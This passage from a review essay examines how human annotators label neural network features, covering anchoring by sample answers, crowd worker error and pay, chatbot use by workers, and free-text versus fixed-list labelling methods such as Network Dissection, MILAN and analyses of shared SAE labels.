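These figures alone don't prove that the workers copied the samples, because "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, and the workers and the sample writers may have arrived at it independently. To test this, Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions for these two tasks, with and without samples.

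| Task and pattern | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Reference, "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The students also varied their wording more without samples, using 10 different patterns for duration and 9 for reference, compared with 4 and 5 when they had samples. The 38% shows that the task itself accounts for part of the "how long" pattern. With only ten participants, the effect sizes are uncertain, but both differences are large and in the same direction.

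The copied patterns also affected conclusions about models. On seven of the benchmarks, the researchers trained models, mostly the smaller of two versions of the language model T5, only on questions that contained the pattern. These models averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. Training on all the data narrowed the gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. A test set full of one pattern can therefore make a model look more capable than it is. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the pattern.

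The same thing may not happen with feature labels. These workers were inventing questions, so they could follow a sample almost word for word and still complete the task. Someone who labels a feature has to fit the description to the examples shown, which leaves less room for copying. A more plausible risk is that sample answers affect the kind of label people look for. An annotator who has read the sample "text about government economic policy" may look for a topic, while one who has read a sample about the letters "Ent" may look for a spelling pattern. Researchers could test this by giving all annotators the same features, but showing half of them only topics as sample answers and the other half only spelling patterns.

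Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a large, varied pool of samples and showing each annotator a different random selection. The growing list of labels in the BERT study instead encouraged annotators to reuse existing names. A shared list keeps names consistent, which makes clusters easier to count and compare, but it also gives the first annotators' choices more influence over everyone else's.

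### Revising guidelines between rounds

Researchers often revise their instructions after a trial round. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2023) reports what happened to agreement after such a revision. Three students with a background in finance or economics labelled sentences from company reports using six types of "capital", such as financial, human or natural. The guidelines described each type and gave examples and advice on difficult cases. Each annotator also received individual training.

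The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators could choose up to two types per sentence, so the weighting gave partial credit. In the first round, the three pairs of annotators scored 0.27, 0.35 and 0.35. The researchers then improved the guidelines and discussed common misunderstandings with each annotator. In the second round, two pairs' scores rose to 0.45 and 0.60, while the third pair's stayed at 0.35.

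The improvement may be due to better guidelines, the individual feedback, or practice. The text also changed, from a report by Monster Beverage to one by Chevron. Some of the remaining disagreement came from long sentences that mention several types of capital, where two annotators could make different but defensible choices. Clearer definitions would not fix that, but a rule for dividing or ranking the types might.

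The same paper includes a cleaner test that uses language models instead of people. Fonseca and Cohen kept the sentences and the question fixed and changed only the category definitions. Removing the definitions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7% on scientific text and 8.2% on financial text. The models still did far better than chance because the category names are informative on their own.

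The researchers then paired names with the wrong definitions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 model often followed the new definitions, while smaller models mostly kept to the usual meanings. Even GPT-3.5 followed some swaps much less often than others. Changing only the written definitions can therefore change the labels, at least for models from 2023. The result only suggests that the same may be true of people.

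### Do detailed instructions install the researcher's theory?

One objection to detailed instructions is that they defeat the purpose of asking annotators. If researchers explain in advance what counts as a good label, annotators will repeat the researchers' own theory, and their agreement will show only that they can follow directions. Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activity instead of testing ready-made categories, partly out of a related worry that a human choice of concepts could bias the interpretation. Their priority rule then reintroduced such a choice when annotators named the clusters.

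The objection is right that higher agreement after a revision is not enough to show that the labels became more accurate. If annotators were instructed to name each cluster after the most common first letter of its words, they would agree almost perfectly, but the labels would reveal very little about BERT.

But vague instructions leave each annotator's own theory in place. Marks and colleagues found that annotators attended to topics and missed grammar. The three workers who wrote about whiskers, rows of lines and radiating lines seem to have had different ideas of what a description should capture. These assumptions are harder to deal with than a written rule because readers can't inspect them. Some differences in annotators' assumptions will show up as disagreement in the data, but an assumption they all share, such as a preference for topics, will go unnoticed because they will agree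 with each other.

One solution is for the instructions to list what annotators should check, without ranking the possible answers. A form could ask separately whether the examples share a topic, a grammatical form, a position in the sentence or a spelling, and allow "no" each time. This would make a priority rule unnecessary and show when several descriptions fit. But it would take longer, and annotators might feel obliged to find something under every heading. Researchers could measure that effect by asking a second group of annotators simply to describe a random subset of the same features.

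## How much do annotators' effort, pay and expertise matter?

A detailed form helps only if annotators take the time to complete it. Most crowd workers earn a fixed sum per task, so every extra minute lowers their hourly pay. Annotators can spend very little time on a label, as they did for MILANNOTATIONS, the vision dataset with three labels per unit.

### Half a minute per label

For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to describe 20,272 units from seven vision networks, including image classifiers and image generators. Workers based each description on the 15 images that activated the unit most.

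Workers could spend up to an hour on a label, but early trials showed that they needed only about 30 seconds. They earned $0.08 per label, or $9.60 an hour at that speed. These figures give the size of the whole effort, before any platform fees:

- 20,272 units × 3 workers = 60,816 labels
- 60,816 labels × $0.08 = about $4,870
- 60,816 labels × 30 seconds = about 507 hours

Thirty seconds for 15 images is two seconds per image, including the time to type the label. That is enough to name something obvious, such as headlights or red objects, but leaves little time to check a first guess. A worker who thinks of "whiskers" after a few images would have to go back through the set to see whether the unit also responds to other thin lines. The labels are short, averaging roughly three to six words depending on the layer.

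The one-hour limit makes little difference when workers are paid per label. Someone who spent five minutes on each unit would earn $0.96 an hour.

The researchers only accepted workers who had at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. Workers also had to pass a test in which they picked the best description for each of two units from another network. The test can exclude people who misunderstand the task, but picking a good description is easier than writing one, and the test can't detect someone who passes and then stops trying.

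Whether half a minute is enough depends on how the labels are used. The researchers used them to train MILAN, and a model can learn from many noisy labels if the labels are wrong in different ways. But someone who wants to know what one particular unit does has only three hurried descriptions of it. In the same 507 hours, three workers could have spent five minutes each on about 2,000 units. Bai and colleagues concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to be the standard for comparing labelling methods.

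### Why small error rates ruin labels for rare concepts

Workers also make mistakes on simpler tasks, such as selecting the images that fit a label. *Beyond Top Activations* measured this with images from ImageNet, a collection of photos already labeled with what they show. It used 10 neurons with 600 images each, collected nine ratings per image, and estimated that about 23% of the ratings were wrong. The earlier 2025 version of the study estimated 13%.

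A 23% error rate does limited damage when annotators see only top-activating images. If a label fits 90% of those images, one worker's "yes" is still right about 97% of the time. The errors become a problem when researchers look at the whole dataset, where most concepts are rare.

If 10 of 1,000 images show an ibex, a worker who is wrong 23% of the time will select about 8 of them and about 228 of the other 990. Only about 3% of the selected images will show an ibex.

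Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let π be the share of images that contain the concept and η the error rate. If k workers all answer "yes", the probability that the concept is present is

π(1 − η)ᵏ ÷ [π(1 − η)ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ]

For one worker, with π = 0.01 and η = 0.13, this is 0.0087 ÷ (0.0087 + 0.1287), or about 6%. The table gives results for one, two and three workers. The first two columns of results assume workers make mistakes independently.

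| Workers who all say "yes" | 13% error | 23% error | 23% error on average, but higher on some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Two | 31% | 10% | 6% |
| Three | 75% | 27% | 10% |

Workers' errors are probably not independent, because a picture that misleads one worker will often mislead another. For example, a mountain sheep looks like an ibex to most people. The last column uses a model from the appendix of *Beyond Top Activations* that lets the error rate vary between images and was fitted to the workers' ratings. Under this model, on roughly one image in eight, most workers would be wrong, and asking more of them would not help. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some of the apparent mistakes could be errors or ambiguities in ImageNet's own labels.

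The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally common. Because the form asked workers to select matching images, someone who skips through it will miss matches more often than select wrong images. But even if workers caught 77% of the matches and wrongly selected only 5% of the other images, a single selection would be right just 13% of the time for a concept present in 1% of images.

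These errors also affect a label's score. If a neuron were active on every ibex and nothing else, the label "ibex" would be perfect. But if one worker with a 23% error rate judged every image, the correlation between the neuron's activations and the worker's answers would be about 0.13. For a concept present in half of the images, the correlation would be 0.54. A low score can therefore come from a bad label, a rare concept with noisy ratings, or both.

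### Choosing images and combining answers

One solution is to collect more ratings, but this quickly becomes expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that checking one label against all 50,000 images in its dataset would cost about $600. The researchers reduced this cost in two ways.

The first was to favour the most informative images, as described earlier. The selection has four steps:

1. SigLIP, the image-and-text model introduced earlier, estimates how well the label fits each image.
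2. For each image, a program calculates how far the neuron's activation is from its average and how far SigLIP's estimate is from its average, then multiplies the two. A large product, positive or negative, means that the image matters a lot for the correlation.
3. The program draws 80% of the sample in proportion to the size of these products and 20% uniformly at random.
4. After workers have rated the images, it multiplies each image's contribution by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a uniform draw and q is its actual chance.

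The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, including those SigLIP gets wrong. It also keeps p/q at 5 or below, which prevents one unlikely image from dominating the result.

This reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, but the benefit depended on how well SigLIP could detect the concept. With 180 images, the average relative error fell from 0.68 to 0.09 when SigLIP's detection was almost perfect, but stayed at about 0.27 when it was little better than chance.

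The second improvement was to combine ratings with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept was to be present before anyone had rated the image. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by (1 − η)/η, which is about 3.3 at a 23% error rate, and each "no" divides them by the same number. A majority vote, by contrast, counts two "yes" answers out of three as a "yes", however rare the concept. Using the prior cut the number of ratings needed about threefold.

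Together, the two methods cut costs about 40-fold. The main study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $2,160. The researchers estimate that using random sampling and majority votes instead would have cost about $90,000.

However, the most accurate version takes its prior from SigLIP, so the result is partly a machine judgement. If two workers say "yes" and one says "no", the final probability is 77% with a SigLIP prior of 50%, but 3% with a prior of 1%.

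Researchers can avoid this by using the same prior for every image. *Beyond Top Activations* also reports results with a fixed prior of 5%, but they are noisier. In the test with known answers, it took about 800 human ratings per neuron to match the accuracy of SigLIP alone, while the main study collected 540 for each label. Purely human scores were more accurate than the other options only above about 1,000 ratings. The test used ImageNet class names, which may be easier for SigLIP than the odder labels that neurons can receive, so the model's advantage could be smaller in practice.

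### Detecting careless workers

The method above assumes that all workers are equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each worker's error rate without knowing the right answers. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each worker disagrees with these answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to reliable workers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

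Weighting annotators by their accuracy can reverse a majority vote. Suppose the odds that an image shows an ibex start out even. Two workers who are wrong 40% of the time say it does, and a third who is wrong 5% of the time says it doesn't. The two "yes" answers multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and the "no" divides them by 19, so the final odds are more than 8 to 1 against an ibex.

The method needs workers who each answer many items and whose items overlap. It suits tasks with fixed answers better than free text, where someone first has to decide whether "legs of birds" and "the legs of animals" count as the same answer. It weights workers by how much they agree with others, so if most of them share a mistake, anyone who is right will get less weight.

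A simpler approach is to build a check into each response. Bai and colleagues discarded a response if the label the worker chose as the best of four wasn't among those the worker had rated highest. They kept 1,744 of 2,400 responses for one network and 443 of 600 for the other, and so discarded about 27% overall. All the workers had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, which suggests that a good record on the platform doesn't guarantee careful answers.

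The check also lets many careless answers through. Someone who picks all four ratings and the best label at random will pass 36% of the time, because ties are common on a five-point scale. If random clicking caused all the failures, about 42% of the original responses and a fifth of those the researchers kept would have been random. The real share may be lower, since careful workers also make mistakes and some may have had a good reason for an inconsistent answer. For example, a worker could give a vague label the top rating for accuracy, then choose a more specific one as the best match.

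### Does higher pay produce better labels?

These feature studies didn't vary pay, so the evidence on pay comes from other tasks. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) offered Mechanical Turk workers different amounts for tasks such as putting traffic camera images in order. Workers who were offered more completed more tasks but did not do them more accurately.

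Bonuses for accuracy can work better. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that these bonuses improved quality on some tasks, including proofreading, and made no difference on others. They concluded that bonuses help only where more effort leads to better work.

Labelling a feature probably meets this condition in part. A worker who checks a first guess against all 15 images will catch some labels that are too narrow, and a bonus might encourage that. But more effort won't help someone recognise an animal they have never heard of. Researchers also need to know the right answer to award a bonus. They could mix in a few final-layer neurons, whose function is known, and pay extra for describing those correctly.

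A flat rate per label encourages what survey researchers call satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer. Krosnick (1991), in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, argued that people do this more when a question is difficult and less when they are able and motivated. If the same applies to labeling features, the weakest labels will mostly be on the hardest units. An annotator might give a polysemantic neuron a vague label such as "objects" because finding its separate meanings would take too long, and a reader could easily mistake the vagueness for a property of the neuron.

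### Workers who use chatbots

Workers can now save effort by giving the task to a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% of workers on a text summarisation task used one when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

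More recent estimates vary with the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 participants in total, found that the share of responses written with a model's help ranged from under 10% on Prolific, another recruitment platform, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk, with little sign of them elsewhere. The two Mechanical Turk figures measure different things, since a person can use a model for help without having it complete the whole survey.

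Language model use is hard to detect, although some cases are obvious. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), researchers report that up to 45% of submissions in their own studies clearly involved a language model. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

MILANNOTATIONS predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the workers probably wrote its labels themselves. Researchers running a similar project on Mechanical Turk today would have less reason to assume this, especially if the task requires written descriptions, which are the easiest to get from a chatbot. Tasks where workers click on images are harder to automate.

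Model-assisted answers may look better than those of a hurried worker. Veselovsky and colleagues found that they were of high quality but unusually similar to each other. This similarity is a particular problem for feature labels, because three workers who consult the same chatbot may agree without giving three independent opinions. If researchers then used these labels to test an automated judge, they would partly be comparing one model with another.

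### Crowd workers and experts

Several non-experts can sometimes replace one expert. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) compared the two groups on language tasks in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* and found that matching an expert at rating the emotions in news headlines took an average of four non-expert answers per item. Combining answers works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, so it fails when people share a misconception.

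*Beyond Top Activations* has the most direct comparison for features. Three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the 10 neurons in the test with known answers. Their agreement was 0.774 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for groups of raters, compared with 0.395 for the crowd workers.

The gap between the researchers and the workers probably has more to do with care and familiarity with the classes than with knowledge of neural networks. Recognising an ImageNet class requires no technical training, but the researchers had helped select the classes and had an interest in getting good data. The workers earned $0.05 per 15-image task and spent about one second on each image. Paying ordinary workers to spend longer and giving them some training on the classes might close much of the gap, but nobody has tested this on the same images.

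Knowledge matters more when labels contain specialist terms. The researchers warn that crowd studies may favour simple descriptions over complex ones for this reason. If a neuron responds only to ibex, one method might label it "ibex" and another "animal". Workers who don't know the word "ibex" may select the wrong images, so the more accurate label could lose part of its advantage. One task in the 2025 version of the study asked for pictures of a "ground beetle" and suggested an image search to anyone unsure, but a search would use up most of the 15 seconds. For medical scans or satellite images, researchers may need annotators from those fields.

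Experts can also have a preferred outcome, especially when they evaluate their own method. To guard against this, researchers at Google DeepMind hid the source of each feature from their raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). The raters classified features from a new type of SAE and a standard one as interpretable, uninterpretable or possibly interpretable. The ratings were about the same for both types. Hiding the source keeps raters from favouring one type, but it doesn't correct a habit that affects both equally, such as being too generous with vague patterns.

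### Problems that more effort does not fix

Some labels are impossible to check, however hard workers try. MAIA, a labelling system in which a language model runs its own experiments on a neuron, sometimes returned the label "Undetermined Selectivity", and a worker can't sensibly decide which images match that label. Such labels may help explain why workers agreed less in the main part of *Beyond Top Activations* (kappa of 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other) than in the test with ImageNet class names (0.395).

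More time also can't make up for missing evidence, so it would often be better to pay annotators to look at some near misses than to spend longer on the same top-activating images.

Expertise also does not remove assumptions that the experts share. The raters who overlooked grammar in the study by Marks and colleagues were machine learning researchers. Hiring more of them, or paying them to take longer, might only have produced more labels about topics.

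## Should labels be free text or come from a fixed list?

The raters who described features for Marks and colleagues often overlooked grammar, although they were free to write labels such as "plural nouns". Annotators who choose from a fixed list can't use a label that is missing from it, but they all use the same words, which makes their labels easy to count and compare.

### How Network Dissection assigns labels

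The best-known fixed-list method labels units in vision networks and needs people only to build the list. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined five image datasets in which people had already marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes. The combined dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts. Most marks apply to exact pixels, but scene and texture marks apply to whole images. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

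The researchers merged synonyms and ignored position words such as "left" and "front", so that each concept corresponds to an English word. A black pixel from a region marked "left front cat leg" therefore counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". If a unit responded only to left legs, the list would have no label for that.

To label a unit, a program takes four steps:

1. It runs all the images through the network and records the unit's activation at every location.
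2. It treats only the strongest 0.5% of these activations as active.
3. It compares the active regions with the marks for each concept, using intersection over union.
4. It gives the unit the concept with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 6,000 pixels across the dataset, that the marks for "lamp" cover 10,000, and that 1,000 pixels are in both. Together they cover 15,000 pixels, so the score is 1,000 ÷ 15,000, or 0.067. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although five sixths of its active area lies outside lamps. If only 500 pixels overlapped, the score would be 500 ÷ 15,500, or 0.032, and the unit would not count as a detector of anything.

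The cutoff of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of labeled units but not the ranking of the networks, so the ranking is more reliable than the counts.

The 0.5% rule also limits how well a unit can match a very common concept. If black covered 20% of all pixels, a unit whose active regions were entirely black would score only about 0.5 ÷ 20, or 0.025, and would not be labelled "black" however reliably it detected the colour.

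### What happens when a concept is missing from the list

A unit whose concept is missing from a fixed list gets either the nearest match or no label. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that such a unit will look uninterpretable even if people can easily understand it. They also compared their program's labels with descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. People described one unit as "horizontal lines", and the program labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as "windows", and the program labelled it "chequered".

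The people weren't necessarily right, but the two labels lead to different conclusions about the network. "Crosswalk" suggests that it has a detector for street markings, while "horizontal lines" suggests a much simpler detector that also responds to crosswalks.

A test with crowd workers shows how the list can change a result. For each unit in a network trained to recognise scenes, workers saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. The researchers selected the units for which workers accepted the human description. For these units, they then measured how often a second group of workers accepted the same descriptions and how often workers accepted the program's labels.

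| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human description accepted again | Program's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The comparison favours the human descriptions because every one had already passed a check. But that doesn't explain why the program did much worse in layer 1 than in layer 5. The researchers say this happened because Broden's colours and textures were enough to describe only a minority of the units in the lowest layer.

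This affects conclusions about how interpretability changes with depth. By the human descriptions, the share of interpretable units rises from 59% in layer 1 to 76% in layer 5. If we count only the units in this set that the program labelled acceptably, the share rises from about 22% to 54%. These figures are rough, because the program may also have found good labels for some units outside the set. Still, most of the apparent increase could arise because the list has hundreds of objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours.

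The list matters less when researchers compare two versions of the same network. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random combinations of them, which kept all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Both counts used the same list, so the drop is good evidence that the original units are special in some way.

Comparisons between networks trained differently are less reliable. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, and the researchers suggest this is because recognising a scene requires detecting many objects. The list of labels may also contribute to the difference. Much of Broden comes from ADE, a collection of scenes, while ImageNet has separate classes for similar breeds of dog. If the list contains "dog" but not the breeds, detectors for ten breeds will count as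 one concept. Nobody appears to have tested how much of the difference the list explains.

### What free text adds

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives examples of what a fixed list can miss. MILAN, the model trained on people's descriptions, labelled one neuron "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent on the lists used by Network Dissection or a related method. Another neuron responds to grass near animals, but not to grass on its own. A list might include "grass" or "animal", but either label would leave out that the neuron responds to the combination.

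Free text doesn't guarantee specific labels, because "objects" is also free text. MILAN therefore favours descriptions that people rarely use for other neurons. It chooses the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe the neuron's top images E as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. Suppose people would write "objects" for these images 10% of the time and for neurons in general 5% of the time. For "splashes of water", the figures are 8% and 0.05%. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores −1.01, so MILAN selects the more specific label even though people would write it slightly less often for these images.

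Free-text labels also allow mistakes that are hard to predict. People described one neuron as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, but MILAN labeled it "noodle dishes".

### One thing, many names

Free text also makes it hard to tell when two labels mean the same thing. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied which words people spontaneously choose for things they might want from a computer. In all five areas tested, two people had less than a 20% chance of favouring the same term. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would therefore fail most of the time.

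Two annotators' free-text labels can be unlikely to match even when one name is clearly the most popular. If pᵢ is the share of people who would use name i, two people match with probability Σ pᵢ². Suppose 35% of annotators would call a feature "headlights" and 5% would use each of 13 other phrases. Two annotators would give the same label with probability 0.35² + 13 × 0.05², or about 16%. Three annotators would all match only about 4% of the time, although they might all have seen the same pattern.

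The 1987 figures come from a different task, and exact matches are probably even rarer for labels several words long. Three workers described one unit in MILANNOTATIONS as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". A person can see that these labels are close, but the differences in wording make it hard for researchers to search or count thousands of labels by computer.

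"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features", the paper that introduced MILAN, tested whether blurring the faces in a training set stops a network from learning to detect faces. The study searched MILAN's free-text labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected the matching neurons by hand. It found 213 face neurons in networks trained on ordinary images and 142 in networks trained on blurred ones. Inspection can remove false matches, but the search would still have missed a face neuron labeled "portraits". The size of the drop is reliable only if the search missed a similar share of face neurons in both groups.

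Furnas and colleagues proposed storing many alternative names for each item, which improved success rates three- to fivefold in their tests. This would also help people search feature labels, but someone has to decide which labels mean the same thing. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which introduces a method for labelling SAE features, compares its labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. One feature is labelled "gu- prefix" in one set and "Gu followed by letters or syllables" in the other, which mean the same thing. Another is labelled "forever" in one set and "lasting, enduring, eternal states" in the other. These labels disagree, because only the longer one predicts that the feature will respond to "eternal". The strongest activations were all on the word "forever", which fits both labels.

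### Are fixed-list labels less accurate?

Existing comparisons don't consistently show that free text is at least as accurate as a fixed list, though in theory it should be, since free text can include any word on the list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* measured how closely different labels resembled people's descriptions using BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. The last column of the table shows how closely people's descriptions resembled each other.

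| Network and training images | Network Dissection | MILAN | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's labels were closest to people's descriptions, but Network Dissection's one-word labels were about as close to those descriptions as the descriptions were to each other. MILAN learned from descriptions like these, and a model that produces typical wording will score well even when a more unusual label would be more accurate. The scores therefore don't show that either method describes neurons better than people do.

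The results differ when labels are scored by activations. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels from a long word list, did well against free-text methods in two comparisons described earlier. It scored far higher than MILAN on the generated images that Kopf and colleagues used, and it matched or beat Describe-and-Dissect over the whole activation range.

These results show that a good method with a long list can beat a weaker method that writes its own labels. They don't show that lists are more accurate in general, because the methods differ in much more than the form of the label. Not all list methods do well, either. Compositional Explanations, which joins listed concepts with "and", "or" and "not", scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in the BERTScore comparison. The researchers attribute this partly to its smaller vocabulary and partly to its complicated formulas. The formulas probably also score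 badly because they don't resemble sentences.

Lists have one practical advantage for accuracy, which is that once people have marked the concepts, a program can compare each unit with every concept across the whole dataset. For a layer of 256 units and Broden's 1,197 concepts, that is about 306,000 comparisons. Someone who writes a label after looking at 15 images has tested very few alternatives. A better experiment would give the same annotators the same features, randomly assign each feature to a list or a blank box, and score both sets of labels on new inputs.

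### How specific is a three-word label?

Annotators who write freely can still end up with a small vocabulary. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed expert-written labels that Marks and colleagues had released for SAE features in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The labels average about three words, and the 722 features have only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", is used for 101 features, and 82% of features share their label with at least one other.

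McCann calls it descriptive collision when several features have the same label. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings. The label can be true of every feature it is given to, but a reader who knows only the label can't tell which feature it refers to.

To measure the effect, McCann uses mutual information, here the amount that a label reduces uncertainty about which feature someone has picked at random. For N features, of which nₐ have label a, the resolution of the labels in bits is

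I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

The sum has one term for each distinct label. Suppose four features have the labels A, A, A and B. Picking one at random leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which feature it is. Label B identifies its feature, but label A, which comes up three quarters of the time, leaves three candidates. The remaining uncertainty averages ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the labels remove 0.81 of the 2 bits.

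The labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify one of the 722 features, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about 0.93 of those bits, or a third.

McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia and mentions removing one duplicate, which should leave 746, not the reported 722. Anyone who needs exact figures would need to recalculate them from the released labels, but the 24 missing features could not change the main result much. The labels would resolve about 71% of the total if each missing feature had a unique label, and about 68% if all 24 were labeled "plural nouns".

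### Does it matter that features share labels?

The repetition in this collection is weak evidence about SAE features in general, because Marks and colleagues did not choose features at random. They studied how a model matches verbs to subjects in four sentence structures, and how a classifier uses gender to tell professors from nurses. A search for features that help choose between "is" and "are" will find many that respond to plural nouns. The 15 most common labels all concern gender or singular and plural forms, and they cover 326 features, or 45% of the collection.

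Repeated labels were also useful for summarizing a circuit. Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit's features and then grouped those with the same function, so that a diagram could show the main steps. Unique names would have made this harder. Each feature already has an index number to identify it, so a label can be useful simply by stating what kind of feature it is.

Resolution is therefore a poor target on its own. If researchers replaced every label with a serial number, the labels would resolve all 9.50 bits without describing any of the features. Annotators using a fixed list, however, must repeat labels when there are more features than concepts. Even if they used Broden's 1,197 concepts equally often to label a million features, each concept would apply to about 835 of them.

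Repeated labels are a problem when they hide differences that matter. McCann has better evidence on this, because 70 of the features also have notes. Notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific text, several languages and the objects of prepositional phrases. Of the 70 notes, 39 include words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except", so the annotators often knew that the short label was incomplete. Anyone who copies only the labels into a new dataset will lose this information.

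This affects how much a reader can conclude from the phrase "the plural nouns feature". If suppressing one such feature changes the verb, suppressing another that responds mainly to plurals in algebra may not. But some of the 101 features may do nearly the same job in different parts of the model. McCann accepts that this repetition could be informative about the model, but a reader can't tell from the labels alone whether features repeat each other or respond to different kinds of plurals.

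Counting exact matches also misses repetition in meaning. McCann counts "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) as three labels. Combining them would lower the resolution by about 0.09 bits. Machine-written labels may vary even more in their wording. On Neuronpedia, one feature is labeled "the plural form of nouns" and another "occurrences of the plural form of a noun", which an exact comparison would treat as different labels. McCann expects repetition to be worse in machine-written labels but has not measured it, and doing so would first require dealing with synonyms.

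McCann proposes two new scores. The simpler one divides a label's accuracy score by the number of features that share the label, so a perfect "plural nouns" label shared by 101 features would score 1/101. This lowers the scores of correct labels just because they are common, and anyone could avoid the penalty by rewording them. The other score, called discrimination, is harder to cheat. It uses pairs of texts, one that activates the feature but not a close neighbour and one that does the reverse, and tests whether a model can use the label to tell which is which. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, whatever its wording. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, McCann estimates that discrimination takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score. McCann has not yet tried it on real labels.

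### Matching several features to one concept

Some researchers instead expect several features to share a concept, and they design their analysis accordingly. Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features from vision models with concepts that people had marked in images. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well a feature's activity matched a concept.

Suppose people have marked 40 images as showing a bird with a striped belly. One feature is active on 20 of these images and another on 15 of the remaining 20, and neither is active anywhere else. The first feature has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. If activity in either feature counts as a detection, recall rises to 35/40 and the F1 score to 0.93. The method builds such groups one feature at a time, adding the feature that best covers the remaining images and stopping when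 another feature would no longer improve the score.

The "either" rule works well when an SAE has divided a concept into separate cases, but less well for the researchers' own example, in which one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies. A bird with striped wings and a plain belly would activate both features without having a striped belly.

A larger SAE has more features to choose from, so it will find better matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an SAE with random weights achieves on the same task. They also made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Larger SAEs matched the marks better but tended to do worse on this second test, and medium-sized ones offered the best balance. Relying on matches alone is risky because a feature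 can match "striped belly" by responding to a background that striped birds often share.

The level of detail in the annotations still limits the results. If people recorded striped bellies but not the colour of the stripes, a feature for brown stripes will look like an incomplete detector of striped bellies. The overall score is also an average over concepts, not features, so features that match nothing on the list don't lower it. An SAE could score perfectly while most of its features remained unexplained. The method works well for testing whether an SAE has captured a known set of concepts, but it can't show what else the SAE has learned.

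### Label freely, then build the list

Researchers can also build the list from the features themselves. Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, did this for the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. Their procedure has three stages:

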